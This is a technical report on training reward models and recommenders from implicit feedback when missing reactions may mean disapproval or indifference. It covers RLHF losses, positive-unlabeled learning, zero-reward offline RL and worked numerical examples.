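# Learning rewards from feedback when silence may mean disapproval or indifference

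## What silence can mean in feedback data

Developers train many AI systems partly on human reactions. When someone rates an answer, copies it, clicks a link or taps a heart, the developer treats this as evidence of what the system should do more often. Most outputs draw no reaction, but a training method still has to handle them, if only by ignoring them. In this report, silence means that a person could have reacted to an output but the system recorded nothing.

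Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to split a column of names in a spreadsheet. She reads the four-paragraph answer, copies nothing, and closes the window without clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. She may have thought the answer was wrong, or neither good nor bad. Or it may have solved her problem, and she went straight back to the spreadsheet because she hadn't come to rate answers. A developer who has only the log can't even be sure she read the answer, because someone who walked away before it appeared would have produced the same record.

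### Why people do not react

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, which a system has to work out from what people do. A thumbs-up is explicit and copying an answer is implicit, but the spreadsheet user gave neither kind of feedback.

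Like her, most users rarely give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and her co-authors attribute this to people having little motivation to interrupt their work. The rate is higher but still low when complaints and corrections typed into the chat are also counted. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which 3.89% contain any feedback.

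Some of this silence comes from satisfied people. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages, since users often end the conversation once they have what they wanted. Web search researchers noticed the same thing long before chatbots and called it "good abandonment", which *Why Don't You Click* (2021) defines as a search that meets the user's need without a click or a new query. For example, someone who looks up a film's running time and sees it on the results page has no reason to click.

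But many silent users are unhappy. Sharma and her co-authors interviewed 16 users of chat assistants about conversations that had gone wrong. Several said they fixed poor answers themselves, and one explained, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting." Others restarted the chat or switched to a competing model, and some of the less experienced users had not known that they could give feedback. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but they do establish that some users get bad answers and give no feedback. A log of ratings would not distinguish these users from satisfied ones who also gave no feedback.

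*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, provides the best current evidence on how often silence means success or failure. Trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. The search engine increasingly answers questions directly on the results page, so users can succeed without clicking. Of the 1,895 queries that ended without a click, the judges marked 53.2% as successful and 46.8% as failures. The team deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these shares do not describe search traffic as a whole, and the judges inferred success from the recordings without asking users. Even so, the error would have to be very large to justify treating all silence as success or all of it as failure. Other behaviour helped only somewhat in separating the successful silent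 queries from the failed ones. A model that used scrolling, time on the page and reworded queries to do this reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5.

Silence can also mean that the person never looked. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a recommender for television shows. A viewer who hasn't watched a show might dislike it, but might equally not know it exists or be out when it airs. Similarly, people may give a chat assistant no feedback on the second half of a long answer because they never scrolled down to it.

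### Two kinds of indifference

In the unexplained cases, "indifferent" could describe two different states of mind. The user may be neutral about the output, finding the answer all right but not something she would miss. Or she may be indifferent to reporting, whatever she thinks of the output. For example, she may have loved the answer but not care whether the developer finds out.

The difference matters because most work on silence uses a yes/no model of preference, in which the hidden preference y is 1 if the person approved of the output and 0 if she did not. A neutral person therefore gets y = 0, the same as someone the answer misled or insulted. Indifference to reporting doesn't change y and affects only whether anyone learns it. Under this model, a developer who records silence as "did not approve" is right about a neutral user but wrong about a delighted user who was too busy to respond.

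Developers can use more than two feedback values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes models that label each step of a piece of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect. With only two labels, someone has to decide whether middling cases count as good or bad. If they count as bad, a system trained on the labels can't learn that a forgettable answer is better than a harmful one.

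### From reactions to a trained model

The usual way to turn human judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer then collects human judgements of its outputs and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, in RL fine-tuning, the developer trains the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

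A reward model is typically a language model with its final layer swapped for a small one that produces a single number. In the most common recipe, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. If r(x) is the score of x, a prompt together with an answer, training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

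Reactions in a product rarely arrive in such pairs. The user sees one answer and reacts to it or does not. A developer can then train the reward model as a yes/no classifier. Write s = 1 if the system recorded a positive reaction and s = 0 if it recorded none, and let p(x) be the probability of a reaction that the model predicts. The loss for one answer is

−[s log p(x) + (1 − s) log(1 − p(x))].

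Training on an answer with s = 1 raises the prediction for similar answers, and training on one with s = 0 lowers it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta this way, labeling each chatbot message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. Each silent user therefore slightly lowers the prediction for answers like the one she received.

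In RL fine-tuning, the language model takes the name policy, written π. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts π so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds this comes close to maximising

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, the model at the start of this stage, and a larger β keeps it closer. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and enough optimization against it will produce answers that score well without being good. This stage requires no user reactions because the reward model stands in for the users. Its scores still depend on whatever the developer assumed about users who did not react.

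### A model of the missing reaction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the recorded reaction as a product of two hidden quantities:

s = y × t.

Here y is the hidden preference, which is 1 if the person approves and 0 if she does not, and t is 1 if she would react when she approves and 0 if she would not. A reaction appears only when both are 1, so the other three combinations all look like silence in the log.

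| y | t | s | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | She liked the answer and copied it |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | She liked the answer and closed the window |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | She would have copied a good answer, and this was not one |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | She did not like the answer and would not have reacted anyway |

The user who never looked at the answer has t = 0, so her y is the opinion she would have formed if she had read it.

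The equation assumes that nobody reacts positively to something they do not approve of. That is roughly true at best. In the Microsoft study, judges marked 6.5% of the clicked queries as failures, and one person Sharma's team interviewed admitted to pasting answers into their work without checking them when short of time. A copy is weaker evidence of approval than a deliberate thumbs-up. The equation also does not account for a thumbs-down, which would reveal y = 0 directly. It suits signals such as copying and hearts, where people can express only approval.

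Four more terms describe how often approval occurs and how often it appears in the feedback. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of research on such data, defines all four, though it uses α for the class prior.

- The class prior, η = P(y = 1), is the share of all outputs that people in fact approve of.
- The label frequency, c = P(s = 1 | y = 1), is the share of approved outputs that receive a positive reaction.
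- The propensity, e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), is the probability that a particular approved output x receives one. Averaged over all approved outputs, it equals c.
- "Selected completely at random", or SCAR, is the assumption that e(x) = c for every x.

Elkan and Noto (2008) formalized SCAR in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. SCAR assumes that the answers with a thumbs-up are a random sample of the answers people liked. This makes the mathematics much easier, but it is often hard to believe for user reactions. Bekker and Davis point out that an advertisement's position on the page influences whether people click on it. Wang and colleagues point out that users copy satisfying factual answers far more readily than satisfying small talk. The hearts at Meta clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often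 left them to say goodbye. Even if people also like the chatbot's answers about tax forms, they will leave few hearts on them.

### A thousand answers

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and people like 400 of them, so η = 0.4. One in ten people who like an answer presses thumbs-up, so c = 0.1. The developer sees 40 thumbs-up and 960 silent answers. People liked 360 of those silent answers, or 37.5%. If the developer records silence as disapproval, each of those 360 is a false negative, an approved output recorded as disapproved.

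The general formula takes two steps. A share ηc of all outputs is approved and gets a reaction, which leaves a silent share of 1 − ηc. A share η(1 − c) is approved and silent. Dividing gives the probability that a silent output had the person's approval:

P(y = 1 | s = 0) = η(1 − c) / (1 − ηc).

With the numbers above this is 0.36 / 0.96 = 0.375. The result depends heavily on c, as these cases with η = 0.4 show:

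| c | Thumbs-up | Silent | Liked but silent | Liked share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 996 | 396 | 39.8% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 960 | 360 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 360 | 640 | 40 | 6.25% |

Before looking at the log, a developer who knew η would give any answer a 40% chance of having pleased its reader. If nine in ten satisfied people react, silence lowers that chance to about 6%, which makes it decent evidence against an answer. Silence is hardly evidence of anything when only one in ten satisfied people reacts, because it lowers the chance only to 37.5%.

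In real products, c can be well below 0.1. Hearts at Meta appeared on about 0.1% of messages. If people liked 40% of the messages there too, c would be 0.0025, and they would have liked 39.9% of the messages without hearts. The 40% is an invented figure, and a heart probably signals more than mild approval.

The formula does not depend on SCAR, because it concerns the silent answers as a group. For a single answer x, the same reasoning applies with P(y = 1 | x) in place of η and e(x) in place of c. Elkan and Noto derive that version under SCAR, where e(x) = c.

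A developer doesn't know η or c, and can learn only their product, 0.04, from the 40 thumbs-up. An assistant that pleased only 40 people, all of whom pressed the button, would have produced the same log. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the general point that a missing label can come from a low class prior or a low label frequency.

### Five ways to treat the silent answers

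The simplest treatment is to count all 960 answers as disapproved, perhaps with less confidence than a real reaction, as Hu and colleagues do with unwatched shows. Positive-unlabeled learning instead treats them as an unsorted mix of liked and disliked answers, and uses an estimate of η or c to allow for the liked ones. A developer can also model t alongside y, estimating for each answer how likely a satisfied person was to react to it. When someone is teaching a system on purpose, the learner can treat silence as feedback, since some trainers stay silent deliberately. The developer can also leave out the 960 answers and train only on the feedback people gave.

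## Treating silence as a negative label

A classifier trained with silence counted as disapproval can still rank answers correctly if satisfied people are equally likely to react to every answer they like. This labeling gets 360 of the 1,000 answers in the example wrong, but under that condition the errors are spread evenly across the good answers. For many purposes, a developer only wants the ranking.

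### Scores that are too low but in the right order

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell answers with a reaction (s = 1) from silent ones (s = 0). With enough data and a suitable model, its output approaches P(s = 1 | x), the probability that answer x gets a reaction. The developer would rather know P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the person approves. Elkan and Noto connect the two. Since only approved answers draw a positive reaction, the chance of a reaction is the chance of approval times the propensity e(x). Under SCAR the propensity is c for every answer, which leaves

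P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

If 60% of people would like answer A and 30% would like answer B, and c is 0.1, the classifier gives them scores of 6% and 3%. Both scores are far too low, but A still ranks above B. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) calls this approach the naive method and notes that the underestimate gets worse as c falls.

The low scores do cause problems for yes/no decisions. No answer can score above c, so with c = 0.1 the usual cutoff of 0.5 would reject everything, including answers that every reader loved. The right cutoff is 0.5c, or 0.05, and setting it requires an estimate of c. Elkan and Noto tested this correction on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points, labeling a fifth of the positives and treating everything else as negative. The corrected boundary closely matched one trained on the true labels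 wherever there were many points of both kinds.

Many uses need no cutoff. A shop that recommends ten products needs only the top ten, and an assistant that drafts several answers and shows one needs only the best. Even in RL fine-tuning, if the reward is the predicted probability, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so a developer can compensate with a smaller β.

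Measuring a classifier's performance takes more care than training it. In the example, a perfect classifier would pick exactly the 400 answers people liked, but only 40 of them have a thumbs-up, so only 10% of its picks would count as correct when checked against the log. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, accept that training a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled cases gives an optimal classifier under mild conditions. They show that the usual performance measures are biased, and that a developer who knows the class prior can correct them.

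### Silent items in recommender systems

Recommender systems have treated silence as a negative label for years, because they have few other negative examples to learn from. Hu and colleagues collected viewing records from about 300,000 television boxes over four weeks, during which about 17,000 programmes aired. Of the roughly 5.1 billion pairs of a box and a programme, only about 32 million, or 0.6%, contained any viewing. Without the other 99.4%, the data would have contained only positive examples, which a model could fit by predicting that everyone likes everything.

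They kept the silent pairs and gave them little weight. If a viewer watched a programme n times, the model's target is 1 when n is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weight on that target is

w = 1 + αn.

With α = 40, which worked well in their experiments, one complete viewing counts 41 times as much as a silent pair. For the television data they used a logarithmic version, because a recorder left running could accumulate hundreds of viewings. The model represents each viewer and each programme by a short list of numbers and predicts interest by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. Training minimises the weighted squared gap between prediction and target, plus a penalty that discourages overfitting.

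To test the model, the team ranked all programmes for each viewer and checked how far down the list the programmes they watched the following week appeared, leaving out any they had already seen in the training period. Random ranking would place these programmes 50% of the way down the list on average. Ranking by popularity placed them at 16.46%, a method based on similar programmes at 10.74%, and the weighted model at 8.35%. At a smaller model size, adding the weights to the same 0/1 targets improved the average position from 10.49% to 8.56%.

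Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, make a weaker assumption about silence, which is only that a customer prefers each item she bought to each item she did not buy. They assume no order between two items she bought or between two she did not buy. For each pair of a bought and an unbought item, training minimises the same loss that developers use to train reward models on pairs of answers, with the bought item in place of the chosen answer and the unbought item in place of the rejected one.

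Rendle and colleagues object to 0/1 targets because every item the shop might recommend next appears in training as a 0. A model flexible enough to fit the data exactly would predict 0 for all of these items and couldn't rank them. Models trained on 0/1 targets work only because developers prevent them from fitting the data exactly. They tested pairwise training on purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop and on a sample of Netflix data with the star ratings removed. On the Netflix sample, a pairwise model with 8 numbers for each user and each film ranked films about as well as a model with 128 numbers trained by the weighted method.

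Their loss is a smooth stand-in for a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. SCAR explains why false negatives needn't spoil it. Let A be the true AUC, comparing liked items with disliked ones, and let q be the share of silent items that people like. Under SCAR, an item with a reaction is a random liked item. When the silent item in the pair is also liked, each wins half the time, so the AUC measured on the log is

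q/2 + (1 − q)A.

With q = 0.375, as in the thousand answers, a model with a true AUC of 0.9 has a measured AUC of only 0.75. But the measured AUC rises whenever the true AUC does, so a developer who picks the model with the higher measured AUC still picks the better one.

These results are weaker evidence about approval than they look, because both teams tested how well a model predicted s (later viewing, purchases or acts of rating) rather than y. Recommending a programme that a viewer would have loved but had never heard of does not improve the model's score. Hu and colleagues gave every silent pair the same weight partly to save computation, and suggest that a more careful version would treat an unwatched programme differently if it aired at an odd hour or at the same time as a favourite.

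Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlocking the Hidden Treasures* that most recommender research still draws its negative examples from silent items, meaning those the user gave no feedback on. They add a neutral class between liked and disliked. For each user, they label the lowest-scoring silent items as negative, up to the number of positive items the user has, and label the remaining silent items as neutral. Adding this step improved a range of existing recommenders on four datasets. Treating all silence alike therefore seems to waste information, even in recommendation, the field where using silent items as negatives works best.

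### Zero reward for unscored experience

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often have large amounts of recorded behaviour that nobody has scored. Some have tried the bolder approach of giving all of it the lowest possible reward.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) trains an agent to imitate an expert by giving a reward of 1 to every step in the expert's demonstrations and 0 to every step the agent takes itself, however good it was. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own steps. Because the agent learns the long-run value of its actions, it comes to prefer actions that lead back to situations the expert demonstrated, even though those actions get a reward of 0.

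In one test, a simulated racing car started at right angles to the track, a position that no demonstration covered. SQIL averaged 375 points against the expert's 480, while an agent that only copied the expert's actions averaged −45. In a lunar-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time. When Reddy and colleagues removed the agent's own zero-reward experience from training, the success rate fell to 12%. Despite its crude labels, that experience helped because it taught the agent what its actions led to.

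The method has a built-in source of false negatives. As the agent improves, more of its own steps match the expert's but still earn a reward of 0. With the default settings, the equal split in each batch keeps the effective reward for imitating the expert at or above half its original value. Reddy and colleagues also recommend stopping training once the loss settles.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied zero reward in more detail in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed log without trying anything new. The algorithms in this study were designed to be cautious about actions that the log did not cover. Yu and colleagues combined a small set of records that had true rewards with a large set that had none, and assigned a reward of zero to each record in the large set.

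Their analysis closely parallels Elkan and Noto's. If a share f of the records of one action in one situation carry the true reward r and the rest carry 0, the average reward is f · r. When the scored records are a random sample of the whole log, f is the same for every action and situation, so every reward shrinks by the same factor. This is the first of three cases in which Yu and colleagues expect zeros to work.

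The second case depends on the quality of the behaviour in the data. Zeros do little harm when the unscored behaviour really is mediocre and the scored behaviour is good, and they can help when the unscored behaviour is good and plentiful, since a cautious algorithm stays close to it. The third case is a long task with far more unscored than scored data. In the study's theoretical bound, the error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from false zeros grows only in proportion to it. The authors expect zeros to hurt when the scored data is scarce and mediocre, and the unscored data is no better.

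The most informative experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Most rows of this table combine 10,000 scored steps with a million unscored ones. Higher scores are better.

| Scored data | Unscored data | Scored data only | Zeros for unscored | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
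| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Training with zeros did better than training on the scored data alone in five of the seven combinations. The two losses seem to have different causes. With expert scored data and medium unscored data, true rewards did no better than zeros, so false zeros can't explain the loss. (Yu and colleagues write that zeros helped in this case, but their figures show a loss.) With medium scored data and random unscored data, true rewards reached 38.9 and zeros 9.9, so here the zeros caused the loss. A refinement that kept only the unscored steps with high estimated value raised the two results to 78.1 and 33.2, both better than the scored data alone.

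The amount of unscored data also mattered. When the scored data was random and only 10,000 unscored expert steps were added, giving those steps zero reward led to a result of 10.0, compared with 71.9 when using their true rewards.

A second set of experiments had a simulated robot arm open and close a door and a drawer. For each task, the team added data from the other three and set the rewards in that data to zero. Success averaged 56.4%, compared with 33.4% without the added data and 41.0% when a learned model predicted the missing rewards. Using the true rewards was only slightly better, at 59.4%. Yu and colleagues stress that about 60% of the added data succeeded at the new task, so most of the zeros were wrong.

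Results behind that average varied widely between tasks. Almost all the borrowed data counted as success at closing the door, because in the other tasks the door was closed from the start. The success rate was 12.3% with zeros and 99.3% with the learned reward model. For opening the drawer, only 0.1% of the borrowed data succeeded, so nearly all the zeros were correct, and they raised the success rate from 16.0% to 61.8%. Opening the door is the best evidence that the method can work despite false zeros, because 47.4% of the borrowed data succeeded and zeros still raised the success rate from 14.5% to 51.9%.

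These results do not show that a missing score indicates failure. Average success fell to 21.4% when the team filtered the borrowed data so that only 5% of it succeeded and nearly every zero was correct, compared with 57.4% when 90% of it succeeded and most zeros were wrong. The borrowed data helped because it contained good behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) offers an explanation. It reports that on many benchmarks, offline algorithms learn good policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign, because they are conservative and stay close to the logged behaviour. Li adds that online algorithms, which try new actions as they learn, are known to be sensitive to the reward. A policy also tries new actions when it writes new answers during RL fine-tuning, so developers of chat assistants cannot rely on the same protection.

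There is still a good argument for using zeros instead of a learned reward model. A zero can only be too low, but a learned model will sometimes score a bad action too highly, and training then pushes the policy towards that action. Yu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why zeros often performed better in their experiments.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues found the opposite in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020). They gave a reward of 1 to demonstrations and 0 to everything else in four tasks with a simulated robot arm. About a quarter of the 8,000 episodes for each task succeeded, and the team randomly picked one in sixteen of those as demonstrations. On a sliding task, an agent trained on these rewards scored 58. Copying the demonstrations scored 181, and using a learned reward that allowed for successes among the unlabeled episodes scored 214.

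This failure is a problem for the argument based on SCAR, because the team chose the demonstrations at random from the successes, as SCAR assumes. The likely reason is that Elkan and Noto's result describes a model that averages over similar cases. Flat rewards do no averaging, so one success gets 1 and a nearly identical success gets 0. Żołna and colleagues compare them to a reward model that has memorised its training data, and Rendle and colleagues criticised 0/1 targets on similar grounds. Giving every success an equal chance of being labelled is therefore not enough if the model can learn which individual cases happened to get a label.

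### When people react more to some answers than to others

With user feedback, constant propensity is usually the first assumption to fail. Suppose an assistant gives factual answers and chatty replies, and the developer counts copying as the positive reaction. People like 50% of the factual answers and copy 60% of the ones they like. They like 80% of the chatty replies but copy only 5% of those, because they rarely have a reason to paste small talk anywhere. The developer therefore sees people copy 30% of the factual answers (0.5 × 0.6) and 4% of the chatty replies (0.8 × 0.05). A classifier that treats silence as disapproval will rank the factual answers far higher, even though people like the chatty replies more.

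More data won't help, because 30% and 4% are the correct copying rates. Even a chatty reply that everyone liked would score lower (5%) than a factual answer that one reader in ten liked (6%).

Without SCAR, the classifier's score is P(y = 1 | x) · e(x), so a better answer ranks above a worse one only if its approval rate is higher by a larger factor than its propensity is lower. The chatty replies have 1.6 times the approval rate of the factual answers but one twelfth of the propensity, so they rank lower. Smaller differences in propensity affect the ranking less. If every propensity is within 20% of c, the largest is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the smallest, so only answers whose approval rates are within a factor of 1.5 can swap places. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for errors in a quantity that its method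 estimates.

The propensity does not have to be constant. If people react more readily to the kinds of answer that more of them like, the product of propensity and approval still rises with approval, so the order is preserved. *PUe* (2026) mentions an earlier method that relies on a similar order-preserving assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* gives two common reasons why some positives are labeled and others are not, which are that the labeled ones are more obviously positive or easier to obtain. The first may well preserve the order, but the second can reverse it. Copying is an example of the second because it depends on whether the text is useful somewhere else.

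A developer can also avoid the problem by comparing only answers with the same propensity. At a propensity of 5%, two chatty replies that 80% and 40% of people like will score 4% and 2%, so they are ranked correctly. If propensity depends on the question and not on the answer, the developer can safely compare several answers to one question. This is no longer safe when a question allows both styles. Someone who asks how to handle a difficult colleague could get a list of steps or a sympathetic reply, and a model trained on whether people copy the answer would favour the list. How far such reversals persist through RL training depends on which answers the training compares.

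Silence is also a reasonable negative label when few silent cases are approved. This can happen because satisfied people nearly always react, or because people like very little of what they could react to, as with recommenders. If a viewer would enjoy one programme in a hundred and c is 0.1, she would enjoy 0.9% of the programmes she has not watched. Nearly all the negative labels are then correct, although unequal propensities can still distort the ranking of the few programmes she would enjoy.

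Chat assistants differ because their developers hope people will like most of the answers. With η = 0.8 and the same c, people like 78% of the answers that get no feedback. Treating silence as a negative label mislabels a larger share of these answers as the assistant improves.

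## Treating silence as a mix of good and bad: positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning uses the class prior η to correct the classifier's total loss on all the silent answers together, without labeling any of them individually. In the running example, the developer can train a classifier without ever knowing which of the 960 silent answers pleased someone.

### Recovering the loss on disliked answers

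Let ℓ₁(x) be the classifier's loss on answer x if the person approved of it, and ℓ₀(x) its loss if she did not. With the yes/no loss for reward models, ℓ₁ is −log p(x) and ℓ₀ is −log(1 − p(x)). A developer who could see every hidden preference would minimise

R = η · E[ℓ₁ | y = 1] + (1 − η) · E[ℓ₀ | y = 0].

Under SCAR, the thumbs-up answers are a random sample of the answers people liked, so they are enough to estimate the loss on liked answers. The loss on disliked answers is harder to estimate because the log contains no answers known to be disliked.

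du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to do without them. Liked and disliked answers make up all outputs in the proportions η and 1 − η. If the developer charges every output the loss for a disliked answer, the average is therefore

E[ℓ₀] = η · E[ℓ₀ | y = 1] + (1 − η) · E[ℓ₀ | y = 0].

Moving one term to the other side gives

(1 − η) · E[ℓ₀ | y = 0] = E[ℓ₀] − η · E[ℓ₀ | y = 1].

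The developer can estimate everything on the right. E[ℓ₀] is an average over all outputs, and E[ℓ₀ | y = 1] is an average over the thumbs-up answers, scored as if people had disliked them. Putting this into the formula for R gives the PU risk:

R = η · E[ℓ₁ | y = 1] + E[ℓ₀] − η · E[ℓ₀ | y = 1].

The developer first computes the loss as if users disliked every answer, then uses the answers that got a thumbs-up to estimate how much of that loss came from answers users liked, and subtracts that amount.

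The 2014 paper derived this for error rates and warned that some common training losses add a penalty that can misplace the classifier's boundary. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, removed this problem for losses that are easier to optimise, including the log loss above.

With the log loss, a flexible model and unlimited data, minimising the PU risk gives each answer the score it would get if silence were counted as disapproval, divided by c. Under SCAR, dividing by c corrects the scale of the scores without changing their order, so any improvement in the ranking must come from how the two losses behave with limited data.

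### Five hundred flagged answers

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of the 1,000 answers as good, including 36 of the 40 with a thumbs-up. If silence means disapproval, the classifier's precision (the share of flagged answers that people liked) is 36/500, or about 7%.

PU learning instead uses the 40 thumbs-up answers to estimate recall. The classifier flagged 36 of them, or 90%, so under SCAR it should have flagged about 90% of all the answers people liked. With η = 0.4, people liked 400 answers, so about 360 of the 500 flagged answers are ones they liked. Precision is therefore about 72%, and the other 140 or so flagged answers are false positives.

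This table shows how the result depends on η. The last column is the number of liked answers the classifier missed plus the number of false positives, divided by 1,000.

| Assumption | Liked answers | Liked and flagged | False positives | Precision | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is disapproval | 40 | 36 | 464 | 7% | 46.8% |
| η = 0.2 | 200 | 180 | 320 | 36% | 34% |
| η = 0.4 | 400 | 360 | 140 | 72% | 18% |
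| η = 0.6 | 600 | 540 | −40 | 108% | 2% |

Even with the right η, 40 thumbs-up answers are a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the 90% runs from about 77% to 96%, so the precision could be between about 62% and 77%.

A developer who trained with the value in the η = 0.2 row would get a useless classifier, even though the error in that row looks moderate. Suppose a perfect classifier flags exactly the 400 answers people liked. A developer who believes there are only 200 will count the other 200 as false positives, for an estimated error of 20%. A classifier that flags nothing misses the 200 answers the developer believes people liked, so its estimated error is also 20%, and training has no basis for choosing the perfect classifier over it. Du Plessis and colleagues prove more generally that learning fails whenever the assumed prior is half the true one or less.

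They also find that errors in η matter less when the true share is high. By their formula, assuming 0.7 when the true share is 0.8 in effect trains the classifier for a share of 0.75, while assuming 0.3 when the true share is 0.4 in effect trains it for 0.25. This is encouraging for chat assistants, if people like most of their answers. The developer still needs a value for η, and whether it can be estimated from the log is a separate problem.

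Another easy mistake is to use the wrong share of liked answers for the pool. If the pool contains all 1,000 answers, the right share is η = 0.4. If the developer has removed the 40 thumbs-up answers, the right share is the one among silent answers, 0.375. With the right share, both pools give the same result. The classifier flagged 464 silent answers, including 324 (90%) of the 360 that people liked. That leaves the same 140 false positives.

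Confusing the two causes only a small error here because c is only 0.1. If half of satisfied people reacted, 800 answers would get no reaction, and people would have liked 200 of them. A developer who applied η = 0.4 to those 800 answers would assume people liked 320.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found this mistake in many studies, which took the labeled positives out of the pool and then ran methods designed for a pool that still contains them. Those methods got worse as the number of labeled positives grew, when more information should have helped. The remedy is to put the labeled positives back into the pool when computing E[ℓ₀]. In one test on small photographs, this raised the accuracy of the plain PU risk from 80.2% to 85.9%.

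None of this helps if people react more readily to some kinds of answer. Suppose the assistant from the previous section gives 500 factual answers and 500 chatty replies. People like 250 of the factual answers and copy 150 of those, and they like 400 of the chatty replies and copy 20. The true η is 0.65. Of the 170 copied answers, 88% are factual, so PU learning estimates that 88% of the 650 liked answers are factual. That gives 574 liked factual answers, more than the 500 that exist, and 76 liked chatty replies instead of 400. Knowing η exactly doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from treating the copied answers as a random sample of the liked ones.

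### When the estimate falls below zero

A classifier can't have −40 false positives, so with η = 0.6 the developer could take the negative count as a warning that the assumed share is too high. But a neural network can produce a negative count even when η is right.

A network that memorises the 40 thumbs-up answers and flags nothing else catches 100% of them, so the PU calculation counts it as catching all 400 liked answers. Since it flagged only 40, its estimated number of false positives is 40 − 400 = −360, and its estimated error is −36%. A perfect classifier would have an estimated error of zero, so minimising this estimate would favour the network that memorised 40 answers, although it misses the other 360 that people liked. Log loss makes this worse because ℓ₀ on the thumbs-up answers has no upper limit, so the estimate can fall indefinitely as the network's predicted probabilities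 for those answers approach 1.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the fact that the true loss on disliked answers can't be negative. They put a floor under the estimate:

R = η · E[ℓ₁ | y = 1] + max(0, E[ℓ₀] − η · E[ℓ₀ | y = 1]).

In practice, the algorithm calculates these averages on small batches of data. When the part inside the maximum drops below zero, or below a small negative tolerance, the algorithm takes a training step in the opposite direction to raise it. This step pushes the memorising network to flag more silent answers or become less certain about the thumbs-up ones.

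The floor removes the advantage of memorising but doesn't identify which silent answers people liked. In the example, the memorising network and the perfect classifier both have an estimated error of zero, so the result depends on whether the network tends to group good answers together.

Kiryo and colleagues showed the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Without the floor, the estimated loss on the training data kept falling and went below zero, while the loss on new digits fell and then rose. With the floor, the loss on new digits did not rise again. The version without the floor also overfitted on all four of their larger tasks, which had 1,000 labeled positives each. The version with the floor beat ordinary training with a few hundred true negatives on three of these tasks and matched it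 on the fourth.

Kiryo and colleagues then gave the method wrong values of η, up to 20% above or below the true value. On the digits, underestimating η did more harm than overestimating it. On the other three tasks, the best result came from a value 10% or 20% too high. They suggest that a larger η makes the floor take effect more often, which protects against overfitting. A developer who is unsure of η should probably err on the high side, though these tests did not cover larger errors.

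*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on this estimator, and newer methods have not clearly replaced it. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared seventeen PU methods and found that none was best overall and that some of the early, simple ones did well.

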